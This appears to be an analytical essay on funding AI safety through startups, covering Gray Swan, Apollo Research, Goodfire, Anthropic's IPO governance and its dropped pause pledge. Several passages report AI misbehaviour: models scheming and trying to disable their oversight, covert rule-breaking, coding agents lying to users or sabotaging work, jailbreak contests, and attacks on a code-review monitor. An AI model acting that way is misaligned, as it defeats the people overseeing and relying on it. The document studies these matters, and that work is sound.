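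The UK's AI Security Institute was among the sponsors of one contest in 2025, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts worked, or about 3%, so the agents had little protection against an attacker who could keep trying. Gray Swan published its findings, so people who had paid nothing could learn from them, but the sponsors also got new attacks to use in improving their defences. This arrangement suits attack testing well because a model developer wants to know how its own system fails. It would be harder to find a sponsor for research that isn't about a particular system.

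Apollo Research began with a similar service but relied much more on donors. It started in London in 2023, with Sharkey among its founders. At first it had no legal organisation of its own, so the US charity Rethink Priorities acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving its donations and handling its administration. Apollo became best known for testing whether models scheme, which means pursuing a goal while hiding this from the people in charge. In December 2024 it reported that five of the six leading models it tested schemed in at least one artificial situation. Some tried to disable their oversight after reading that it would interfere with the goal in their instructions.

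Apollo also worked with OpenAI on a method for training models not to scheme. In 2025 they reported that it cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% of tests. The model also became more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may explain part of the fall. A result like this is clearly useful to a developer, but its competitors can also use it once they have read it.

Apollo has since left its fiscal sponsor and become a public benefit corporation that sells monitoring of coding agents, the AI systems that write and run software. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that safety products can be useful in themselves as well as a source of money. Businesses have an obvious reason to buy monitoring, since they want to stop coding agents from deleting databases or publishing passwords, and Apollo has spent years studying how agents conceal what they are doing.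 It is less obvious how much customers will pay to detect scheming if nearly all the incidents they see are ordinary mistakes.

Goodfire, a San Francisco public benefit corporation also founded in 2024, has tried to make a business of interpretability. Its first product used sparse autoencoders to find features inside language models that software developers could examine and adjust. Conjecture had helped to develop this method and had given it away. Sharkey later joined Goodfire too.

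The Japanese technology company Rakuten has used Goodfire's methods to find personal information, such as names and addresses, in customers' messages. A small program called a probe detects this information from the activity inside a language model as it processes each message. This can cost much less than running every message through a second large model, because the first model has already done most of the computation. Rakuten is paying for a cheaper way to protect its customers' privacy, and the same technique might one day help developers tell whether a model is lying.

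Goodfire also works with biologists. It examined Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute and others trained on DNA, and found internal features that matched known biological structures. A drug company might pay well for a discovery made this way, whether or not it cares about AI safety. Investors think somebody will pay, and they put about $7 million into Goodfire in 2024, $50 million in 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, when they valued it at $1.25 billion.

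Theorem's product is further from its founders' research. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal had worked on proofs about neural networks, including a guarantee of how accurately a tiny network picks the largest of several numbers. Theorem sells proofs about ordinary software, which customers can use now.

### Who paid for the research

A startup can have paying customers and still fund nearly all its research with investors' money. Suppose it spends $3 million a year on research and has sales of $1 million. If making and supporting the product costs $600,000, at most $400,000 is left for research. That covers about 13% of the research budget, and investors pay for the rest. If sales grew to $10 million and product costs grew in proportion, $4 million would be left, enough to pay for all the research. Early investors are betting that this will happen.

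None of these companies appears to have published accounts detailed enough for this calculation. The table lists their products and main known sources of money.

| Company | Product | Buyers | Investors and donors | Published research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Verbalize, then CoEm systems built with Tactics | Transcription users, then unnamed businesses | About $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors | Sparse autoencoders and other early interpretability work |
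| Elicit | Assistant for reviewing scientific papers | Researchers and their organisations | Donors to Ought, then $31 million from investors by February 2025 | Ought's work on dividing questions into checkable steps |
| Gray Swan | Attack testing, filters and contests | AI developers, other businesses and public bodies | Private investors | Automated attacks and contest results |
| Apollo Research | Monitoring of coding agents | Businesses that use these agents | Donors, before it became a company | Tests for scheming and training against it |
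| Goodfire | Tools for examining and adjusting models | Businesses and scientific organisations | About $207 million from investors by February 2026 | Interpretability of language and biology models |
| Theorem | Software verification | Businesses that need reliable code | $6 million from investors | Proofs about software and, earlier, small neural networks |

Gray Swan's contests are the clearest case of buyers paying for research that everyone can read. Elicit's subscribers pay for a product that came out of safety research, but donors funded the original experiments. Donors also funded much of Apollo's early work on scheming. Goodfire has raised so much from investors that customers have probably paid for only a small part of its research so far. The same is probably true of Theorem, on a much smaller scale.

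While it lasts, investors' money can pay for research that no customer would commission. It did so at Conjecture, where the investors seem to have received little in return. Conjecture published the sparse autoencoder, so other researchers could keep using it after the company ran into trouble. Much of the work on Cognitive Emulation stayed private, and other researchers can't learn even from its failures unless somebody publishes it.

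## Does selling products pull safety research off course?

A safety startup that has spent its investors' money needs customers, and its research may gradually become whatever those customers will pay for. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) that a company can avoid this drift by picking a product whose improvements also reduce extreme risks. Critics reply that such products are rare and that founders are bad at recognising them. The answer depends largely on how much a company learns about rare, grave failures by selling protection against common ones, and nobody seems to have measured this.

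### Hobbhahn's argument

Hobbhahn defines an AGI safety product as one that makes a profit and also makes AGI meaningfully safer. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that could run a research project that would take an expert six months or more. His candidates include monitors for AI agents, interpretability tools and software that automates model testing.

Selling products can pull safety research off course if customers' incentives aren't close enough to the incentives to reduce extreme risk. Hobbhahn calls such products "an actively bad idea" because they pull the company towards less important work. When the incentives are close enough, customers fund useful work and quickly show the company what doesn't work. He thinks this is the case in a few fields, provided two kinds of transfer hold.

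Hobbhahn's argument depends on lessons from today's AI systems applying to later ones. He expects AGI to be a scaled-up version of current models, so he thinks many of today's tools will carry over. A monitor might stay useful even if people could no longer follow a model's reasoning, because the model would still act through code and other things people can read. He accepts that anyone who thinks safety requires a theoretical breakthrough should reject his argument.

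Work on common failures also has to help with rare and grave ones. Few companies will pay to find out whether a model is scheming, but many will pay to stop an agent leaking their data. Sometimes the same missing method would help with both problems, such as a reliable way to read a model's internal states. In other cases, the solution to the common problem partly solves the grave one. For example, access limits that stop a dishonest employee also restrict a misaligned model.

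A rough calculation shows how much this second kind of transfer matters. Suppose a non-profit does one unit of research on grave failures in today's models, and half of it still applies to later models. A company with paying customers does five units of work on common failures. A fifth of that work also helps with grave failures, and half of that fifth still applies to later models. Both organisations produce half a unit of useful research (for the company, 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5). The company produces more only if over a fifth of its work helps with grave failures, or if its sales fund more than five times as much work as the non-profit does. Transfer to later models cancels out here because it halves both totals. It matters more in a comparison with theoretical research, which may not depend on how today's models work.

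Hobbhahn expects companies to be able to pay for much more safety work. He thinks somebody could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing power for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and that venture capitalists would probably supply the money faster than donors. He notes that IT security is 5–10% of the size of the IT market, and suggests that AI safety could reach a similar share. At 5%, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone would imply $840 million of spending on safety products, roughly 30 to 40 times what Zenity makes in a year.

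Hobbhahn warns that a company selling safety tests to AI developers may find that they pay more for tests of ability, or for environments in which to train their models. Another may decide that there are too few AI developers to sustain it and turn to ordinary businesses with unrelated problems. Each step can look reasonable because a bigger company could spend more on safety later, and he worries about falling for this reasoning himself. He thinks theoretical research and most work on AI governance should stay out of for-profit companies. He considers monitoring the most promising candidate for commercial work, but in January 2026 he wrote that the case for it had "not yet been verified in practice". Apollo launched its own monitor the following month and doesn't appear to have published any sales figures.

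### The negative alignment tax

AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, is more optimistic about the incentives. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that some alignment methods make a system more useful, so even a developer with no interest in safety would adopt them. An alignment tax is the extra cost or loss of performance that people often assume comes with aligning an AI system. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* likewise says alignment research will likely be key to keeping a competitive edge.

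The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. This made chatbots less toxic and much more useful, and the leading developers all adopted it. The benefit seems to depend on the model's size. Anthropic found in 2022 that the training improved its large models' abilities, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) lost some of theirs.

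One reader objected that this training rewards both helpful and harmless answers, and that the gain in usefulness may come entirely from rewarding the helpful ones. A developer that rewarded only helpfulness would probably lose nothing and might please customers who dislike refusals. Someone replied, correctly, that refusals are a small part of what the training changes, but they are also the part where customers and the public are most likely to want different things.

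Another reader pointed out that the tax depends on what else the developer could do with the money. If $1 million of safety work brings in $1.5 million, it pays for itself. But if spending that $1 million on making the model faster would bring in $2 million, the developer gives up $500,000 by choosing safety, and a competitor may choose speed instead. Dangerous AI may also remain easier to build than safe AI, even if alignment research makes AI more useful on average. The authors accepted this and said they hoped for methods powerful enough to change it.

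AE Studio's case for alignment startups follows from the same idea. If some alignment methods are commercially valuable, startups can raise money to look for them, test them with customers and train people who later found or fund other safety companies. The usual worry is that these startups would also make AI more capable. AE Studio replies that vastly more people already work on that, so a few startups would make no noticeable difference. In its survey of at least a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also make AI more capable.

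### What customers and investors reward

The basic objection to for-profit safety organisations is that customers usually pay for something that makes their own lives better soon. Revenue lets a company grow quickly, but growth is worthless if the company is going in the wrong direction. Non-profits also have to please their funders, but donors usually want to improve the world. Even BlueDot Impact seems to accept much of this. Its *Incubator Week* page for would-be founders says that a non-profit is often the best fit and that the incentives line up well with those of a business only "in rare cases".

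*AI Safety Needs Startups*, a BlueDot essay by Mawby and Landes (2026), argues that research organisations drift too. Their staff chase grants and conference papers, and can spend years on useless work because nobody has to buy it. A company that makes something useless finds out because it loses money. Mawby and Landes even call mission drift "a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was a mistake.

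This argument is good for tools that people could use today. It is much weaker for research on future dangers, which may have no buyers yet, however good or bad it is. A better reply is that the research often wouldn't happen without a company. Few donors fund AI safety, and a researcher they have all turned down can still try to sell something.

Investors can also pull safety research off course by favoring risky bets. Suppose a startup could either reliably earn enough to support ten researchers or take a gamble with a 5% chance of growing fiftyfold and a 95% chance of bankruptcy. The gamble multiplies an investor's money by 2.5 on average, and an investor with stakes in twenty startups that take it has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. But it would almost certainly end the ten researchers' work. Hobbhahn acknowledges that some good safety research could support a small consultancy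 but would never attract investors.

Safety-minded founders may also be unusually likely to do harm when they pursue profit. *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, written by someone at the startup Coordinal Research, opened a discussion of this problem. One commenter pointed out that these founders differ from others in expecting very powerful AI and AI-driven research, and that the most profitable way to use that foresight is often to build those technologies. Another commenter first claimed that every company founded by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then limited the claim to developers of general-purpose frontier models. This commenter thought narrow products with almost no chance of speeding up AGI were probably good for the world.

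Even a narrow product could speed up the use of AI, though. A reader of Hobbhahn's essay who was thinking of building monitors worried that businesses may be holding back because agents are unreliable. Suppose a business runs 100 agents, which cause 100 ordinary accidents and one well-concealed act of sabotage a year. It buys a monitor that stops 80% of the accidents but only 20% of the sabotage, and then feels safe enough to run 300 agents. The business would probably be pleased with the monitor because accidents would fall to 60 a year, but acts of sabotage would rise from 1 to 2.4.

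Hobbhahn replied that good monitors may well make AI more useful, but that faster coding outside the leading AI companies does very little harm. He also thought that a company building monitors was unlikely to push the frontier further than the hundreds of people who work on it full-time. The reader answered that monitors would still make AI models more profitable, and so more attractive to develop. One small company can't add much to the enormous sums already going into AI or make the world's agents much safer, but both effects grow with its sales.

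### Would an indifferent company have built it anyway?

The same reader proposed a useful test, which is whether the product could have come from an AI company that cares about safety only as much as it must to make money. If so, safety-minded founders may add little by building it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026) makes a similar argument. Suppose an AI company finds at most $50 million of monitoring worthwhile. If a charity gives it $10 million of monitoring, the company can cut its own spending to $40 million and be as safe as before. Research that the company would never have paid for does add to the total amount of safety work.

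An agent monitor mostly fails this test. Apollo's monitor, Watcher, compares each action of a coding agent with what the user asked for and blocks the risky ones, according to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* advertises that Watcher stops agents from leaking passwords or destroying a company's servers, and lets routine actions through so that programmers can work quickly. Any security company would like to sell such a product, and Zenity sells something similar. OpenAI has an automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and others formed an alliance to build and share open-source safety tools, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. Few of these companies have safety as their mission.

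Apollo's research may still make Watcher better than its rivals. Apollo tuned Watcher on tens of thousands of records of real coding agents at work, covering more than 40 kinds of failure. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) reports that agents strategically lie to their users in everyday use. An indifferent company would want to block the consequences of these lies, but would have less reason to investigate how the model learned to lie.

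The test can also be too strict, because markets are often slow. Mawby and Landes point out that people had been paying online since the 1990s, but Stripe didn't make payments easy for programmers to set up until 2010. Selling a good monitor six months sooner could matter a lot if dangerous systems are close. But so many companies now build monitors that the head start is probably shrinking.

An interpretability tool does better, especially early on. A company indifferent to safety would build Rakuten's detector of personal information, but it probably wouldn't have funded the early work on sparse autoencoders. A general method for reading a model's internal states also transfers in the way Hobbhahn is looking for. But as a commenter in the Coordinal discussion warned, a tool may only seem to make a model understandable. Customers can check whether a detector finds addresses, but they have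 no known correct answers to check it against for deception, so the mistake wouldn't show up as falling sales.

The commercial incentive to build a jailbreak filter depends on what the filter blocks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. Ordinary security companies already sell filters that stop attackers from using jailbreaks to extract a customer's data. A filter that stops strangers from getting help with a biological weapon mainly protects outsiders, so a developer indifferent to their safety would build it only as far as the law or its reputation required. Safety researchers disagree about whether either filter matters much in the long run. Some expect developers to solve jailbreaks eventually anyway, and think the central problem of alignment is a different one.

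*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that a product that prevents small accidents may even delay the rules that would prevent large ones, because visible accidents make companies and governments take AI risk seriously. It therefore recommends funding policy campaigns, or ambitious research that companies wouldn't do. A reader of Mawby and Landes's essay similarly called AI's unreliability an important brake on its misuse. The reply was that money and national security drive the AI race, and that fewer obvious mistakes would make it only slightly harder to win public support for a pause. It would also be hard to justify letting preventable accidents happen as a warning to others. A monitor's records could provide the same warning with less damage, if customers agreed to share them.

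### Ways to resist the pull

Founders can try to protect their mission through their company's legal form. Apollo, Elicit and Goodfire are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance a public purpose against investors' returns. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss argues that this status adds little. The directors of an ordinary US company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will pay off in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. The status also gives outsiders almost no new way to hold a company to its purpose.

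Being a public benefit corporation doesn't seem to deter investors. When a reader of Hobbhahn's essay suggested that it might, somebody from the startup Fulcrum Research replied that its early investors hadn't cared, and that the same was probably true of Theorem's. &Truth and Goodfire have raised much larger sums as public benefit corporations. Investors may not mind the status because it commits a company to so little.

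A more basic problem is that investors have power that doesn't come from votes. They usually provide money in stages, so a startup running out of cash needs their help to survive. In Weiss's example, a perfectly public-spirited board controls a startup with one product. A safety feature would make the product worth 10 more to society. The investor threatens to let the startup fail unless it releases the product immediately, and a failed startup is worth 0.

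| Product's value without the feature | Value with it | Board's choice if left alone | Board's choice under threat | Society's loss from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Releases nothing | Releases nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Adds the feature and releases | Releases nothing | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Adds the feature and releases | Releases without the feature | 10 |

The board gives in to an investor only when the unfinished product would still do some good. It is right to do so, because refusing would leave society with nothing. Investors therefore have the most influence over startups whose products are worth having even unfinished.

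Apollo has tried several protections at once. Apollo Research (2026) said it had chosen investors who support its mission, was setting up a separate product team and would still take donations for its governance work and some of its research. One of its three board seats belongs to a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts about AI. A board of six would have two mission directors, so they would still hold only a third of the votes, and the other directors could outvote them unless Apollo also gives them a veto. Investors offered Apollo more money than it was raising, so it could turn some of them away. This may protect it better than the board seats do, but it will have less choice if it ever struggles to raise money.

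Another approach is to limit what the owners can gain. A commenter in the Coordinal discussion suggested that a startup sell an option to buy it for $1 billion. If the startup became worth $3 billion, the option's holder would collect the $2 billion difference, so the founders would have no reason to pursue that gain. Few venture capitalists would accept this. Weiss explains that venture funds look for single investments that could pay back the whole fund, but a $100 million fund that owned 5% of this startup could make at most $50 million. Limits on profit also do little to restrain a chipmaker or cloud company that invests mainly to win a customer or see new technology early.

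Weiss concludes that strong protections are realistic mainly for startups with celebrity founders, whom investors are eager to back on almost any terms. An ordinary startup competes with dozens of others for an investor's attention and can't risk looking strange. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate-governance institute, Weiss suggests that these structures might be better understood as advertising a commitment to safety than as enforcing it. This seems a little too pessimistic about modest measures such as Apollo's board seats, which didn't scare investors away. Weiss also acknowledges that protections can work better in a company that depends less on investors' money, and a small toolmaker needs far less of it than a company training frontier models.

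### Funding research without products

A famous founder may be able to do without customers. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 to build safe AI that is more capable than people. SSI says on its website that its business model insulates safety from short-term commercial pressures. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* reports that SSI has said it won't release anything until it has built superintelligence. In early 2025, when SSI had roughly 20 employees, investors valued it at $30 billion.

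SSI still needs investors to stay patient, and some of them also supply its computing power. In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). 余 puts the investment at $5 billion, but the companies had not revealed the sum, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). Nvidia agreed to invest only after seeing some of SSI's secret research. Alphabet, whose chips SSI had been using, is also an investor. Both could influence SSI in the informal way Weiss describes, even without a seat on its board.

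SSI's plan may also be changing. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company, which had raised $7 billion, might soon unveil a product. Releasing an ordinary commercial model would break its original pledge. Outsiders couldn't see a subtler drift because SSI is secretive. It went two years without a public demonstration, so they can't tell how much of its work concerns safety or use what it has learned.

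LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, has no customers or shareholders. It aims to develop what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own, and might one day serve as a check on AI agents. LawZero started with about $30 million from donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. SSI's $7 billion is more than 200 times as much.

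METR, a Californian non-profit that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, has a particular reason to avoid customers, because they would be the companies whose models it tests. It relies on donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. A developer that dislikes METR's results therefore has no payments to withdraw, but it can still refuse to let METR test its next model.

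Depending on donors is also risky, because there are so few of them. FTX's charitable fund had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in about six months when the company collapsed in 2022. Some donors' wealth also depends on the success of commercial AI. *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* discusses three major funders of AI safety who invested early in Anthropic. One investor defended the decision there, writing that the amount they give is correlated with their net worth and that their giving matters more if AI progresses quickly. So a non-profit with no customers can still have a budget that rises and falls with the value of an AI company.

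### Signs of drift so far

Nobody appears to have compared what safety organisations published before and after they took investors' money, or checked the results against similar non-profits. Individual cases give some idea of the effect. One reader of Mawby and Landes's essay said that safety companies had almost inevitably ended up making things worse. The reply was that Anthropic was the strongest example, but there were too few others to call it a pattern.

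Apollo is a good case to watch because its chief executive described in advance what drift would look like. One of his warning signs was a move from AI developers to businesses with less relevant problems. Programmers can now sign up for Watcher themselves, although Apollo said from the start that it would eventually sell more broadly. Its research has stayed close to extreme risks. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk* lists a paper finding that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward more, and an article arguing that outsiders should routinely evaluate training runs. In September 2026 Apollo tried to defeat OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, and it has since begun to move from attacking other companies' monitors to what it calls embedded evaluations. If anything, that shift takes its research further from the product. But Apollo has been a company for less than a year, and startups rarely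 face much pressure for profits that early.

Conjecture's move from interpretability to Cognitive Emulation was a much bigger change. Its leaders presented the new approach as both safer and easier to sell, so it is hard to tell how far commercial motives drove the change.

Coordinal, which hoped to automate safety research, first planned to be a startup, partly to bring more money into AI safety. By the time it asked for advice in 2025, it had spent two months moving towards becoming a non-profit. It doesn't seem to have lasted long. *AI safety and entrepreneurship*, a list of resources for founders, includes a post-mortem of Coordinal that Ronak Mehta published in May 2026.

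Non-profits can also lose researchers to commercial work. Coordinal asked its question after several people left Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize, a startup that sells environments for training AI agents. These environments are among the products that Hobbhahn warns could draw a safety company away from safety research.

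## What has commercial growth done to safety at Anthropic and OpenAI?

Anthropic is the largest test so far of the idea that a company can sell AI and use the money to make AI safer. Its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021. They reasoned that researchers need access to the most advanced models to study their dangers. Building those models costs so much that the company would need customers. Success would also give it influence over rivals and lawmakers that a small laboratory would not have. Anthropic tells investors that it expects the market to reward safe AI, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

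The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* calls this theory a paradox. Anthropic wants to build more powerful AI to make AI safer, but more powerful AI is more likely to do something dangerous.

Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to its prospectus, as reported in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its shares were sold at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026), so it received about $79 billion before fees. A private sale at the same price was to bring in another $26 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*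 (2026).

This money can pay for a lot of safety research, but it comes with pressure to keep growing. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion on chips, data centres and other infrastructure over the coming decades, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. That is about eleven years of revenue at October's rate. Customers use Claude more when new models come out, and many of the largest have no long contract. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Anthropic therefore can't easily afford to fall behind, whatever its managers believe about the risks.

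### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic's defence against this pressure is an unusual division of votes. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October.

| Share class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
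| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters only |

The founders' Class F share lets them win most shareholder votes even if everyone else votes against them. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and a simple majority usually decides, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. Four founders can therefore settle an ordinary shareholder vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders. Public shareholders could decide a question on which the founders are split, so Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) is nearly,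 but not entirely, right that they will have no voice at all.

The founders have no vote on the directors the trust elects. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the five trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can choose directors who would.

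The trust had not been using all of its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October. The trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors but had left one of those seats vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tied vote. The trust could have regained its majority by filling the seat.

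The trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could also override the trustees, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. They called the trust "a kind of modest experiment". The trust's governing agreement isn't public, so outsiders could not check how large the majority had to be. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust.

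Most founders and employees own stock, so they have a financial interest that the trustees lack. But some of Anthropic's employees are among the people most worried about AI, and they may be harder to persuade to back a reckless plan than outside investors would be, so it is hard to say whether the trust is stronger or weaker than before. Investors are the clearest losers. The first draft of the prospectus contained no founders' share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), so other shareholders would have had more say over the remaining directors.

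Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, argues that this arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but leaves important decisions about safety to a small group. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' share without paying for it. The trust would still choose most of the directors, but Mowshowitz doubts that it would then put safety first, because its members look to him more like good corporate governors than AI safety specialists. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's safety and risk committee are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, which gives some support to this worry.

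None of this forces Anthropic to choose safety when it is expensive. How the company acted when a safety position threatened its business is better evidence of whether it will.

### The Pentagon dispute

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. The department later demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", meaning a supplier that might endanger national security.

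*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors that the dispute could badly damage its reputation however the courts rule, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

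The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the company took in almost $100 million a day. The larger danger was that the designation would drive away other customers, especially those that also sell to the military.

Any effect of the dispute is hard to see in the published numbers. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had just over 1,500 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. By the end of September 2026 it had more than 11,900, and most of that growth surely came from better models. Consumers reacted favourably to the dispute at first, and Claude was for a while the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nobody has published an estimate of how many customers Anthropic gained or lost because of the dispute. If 500 large businesses stayed away, the number of large customers would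 have grown by about 5% less than it otherwise would have, and nobody outside the company would have noticed.

The episode supports one part of Anthropic's theory. A startup that depended on a Pentagon contract would have found it much harder to refuse, so having thousands of other customers gave Anthropic some independence. The refusal also mostly protects people who aren't its customers, so customers didn't buy this safeguard for themselves.

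The evidence on Anthropic's influence over its rivals is mixed. OpenAI reached its own deal with the department within hours of the break and said the agreement included similar limits. Anthropic's stand may have helped make those limits normal, or the department may have found a more flexible supplier.

Anthropic has been less firm with the businesses that provide most of its revenue. A company that depends on many customers can resist any one of them, but not all of them at once. When Anthropic's business customers objected to its data-retention rule for Fable, the company redesigned the safeguard within three months.

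### The promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more powerful than it could safely handle. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes this as the only part of the policy that really bound the company, since the rest was procedural.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic now sets out goals in published "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" and grades its own progress towards them. According to Time, the company still promises to delay development, but only if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. A dangerous model used to be enough reason to stop, but now the company can keep going if a competitor is level with it or ahead.

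Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one careful company stops while the others carry on, and called the revision a renewed commitment to safety.

This is a serious argument, and it follows the logic of the race models. If Anthropic stopped, a less careful company might win. But in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that credibly commits to going slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too. Anthropic's promise was probably never credible enough to do this, because the company could delete it when it became inconvenient. Removing it will make rivals and others less likely to believe its next promise.

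Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month, and at $965 billion in May. The article doesn't claim that investors caused the change, and there is no public evidence that any of them asked for it. Competition alone could explain it. Commercial growth was supposed to give Anthropic the freedom to act more cautiously than its rivals, but by 2026 the company was arguing that it could not stop unless they did.

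A policy based on publication depends on how good the published reports are. METR, the non-profit that takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the dangers of AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Outsiders could not have made this criticism if Anthropic had kept its reasoning secret, so publication has some value, although a bad review doesn't oblige the company to stop.

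### Coxon's resignation and the call to slow down

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a widely shared post, reported in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, he wrote that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, was shocked by such posts but suspected that some of the alarm was marketing before the stock-market listings. That seems an unlikely motive for Coxon, who had just resigned.

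Amodei has answered critics by saying that the tension between safety and speed is central to the company. On 12 September, four days after Coxon left, he published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that AI's capabilities were growing faster than anyone was learning to control it, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. According to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, he proposed that Anthropic give outside evaluators the same access to its models that employees have, that the US regulate the most advanced models, and that the companies cooperate voluntarily until regulation is in place, with a legal waiver from the government. President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about AI's risks "a hoax".

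Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It explained that the call for a slower pace was about models that can fully automate AI research. Anthropic expects companies to be able to train such models soon and considers today's safeguards inadequate for them. This position is consistent, but it is also convenient because it lets Anthropic keep selling all its current models.

In its prospectus, Anthropic says it will let in outside evaluators on its own, but that the rest of the slowdown has to apply across the industry, according to Mowshowitz. He also reads the company's main business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. So Anthropic wants the world to slow down the same process that it tells shareholders it needs in order to beat its rivals. That process is already well under way. Claude led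 about 1% of Anthropic's research and development in March 2026 and 26% in August, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. "Leading" a task means taking it from a general request to a finished result, while a person mainly reviews and approves the work.

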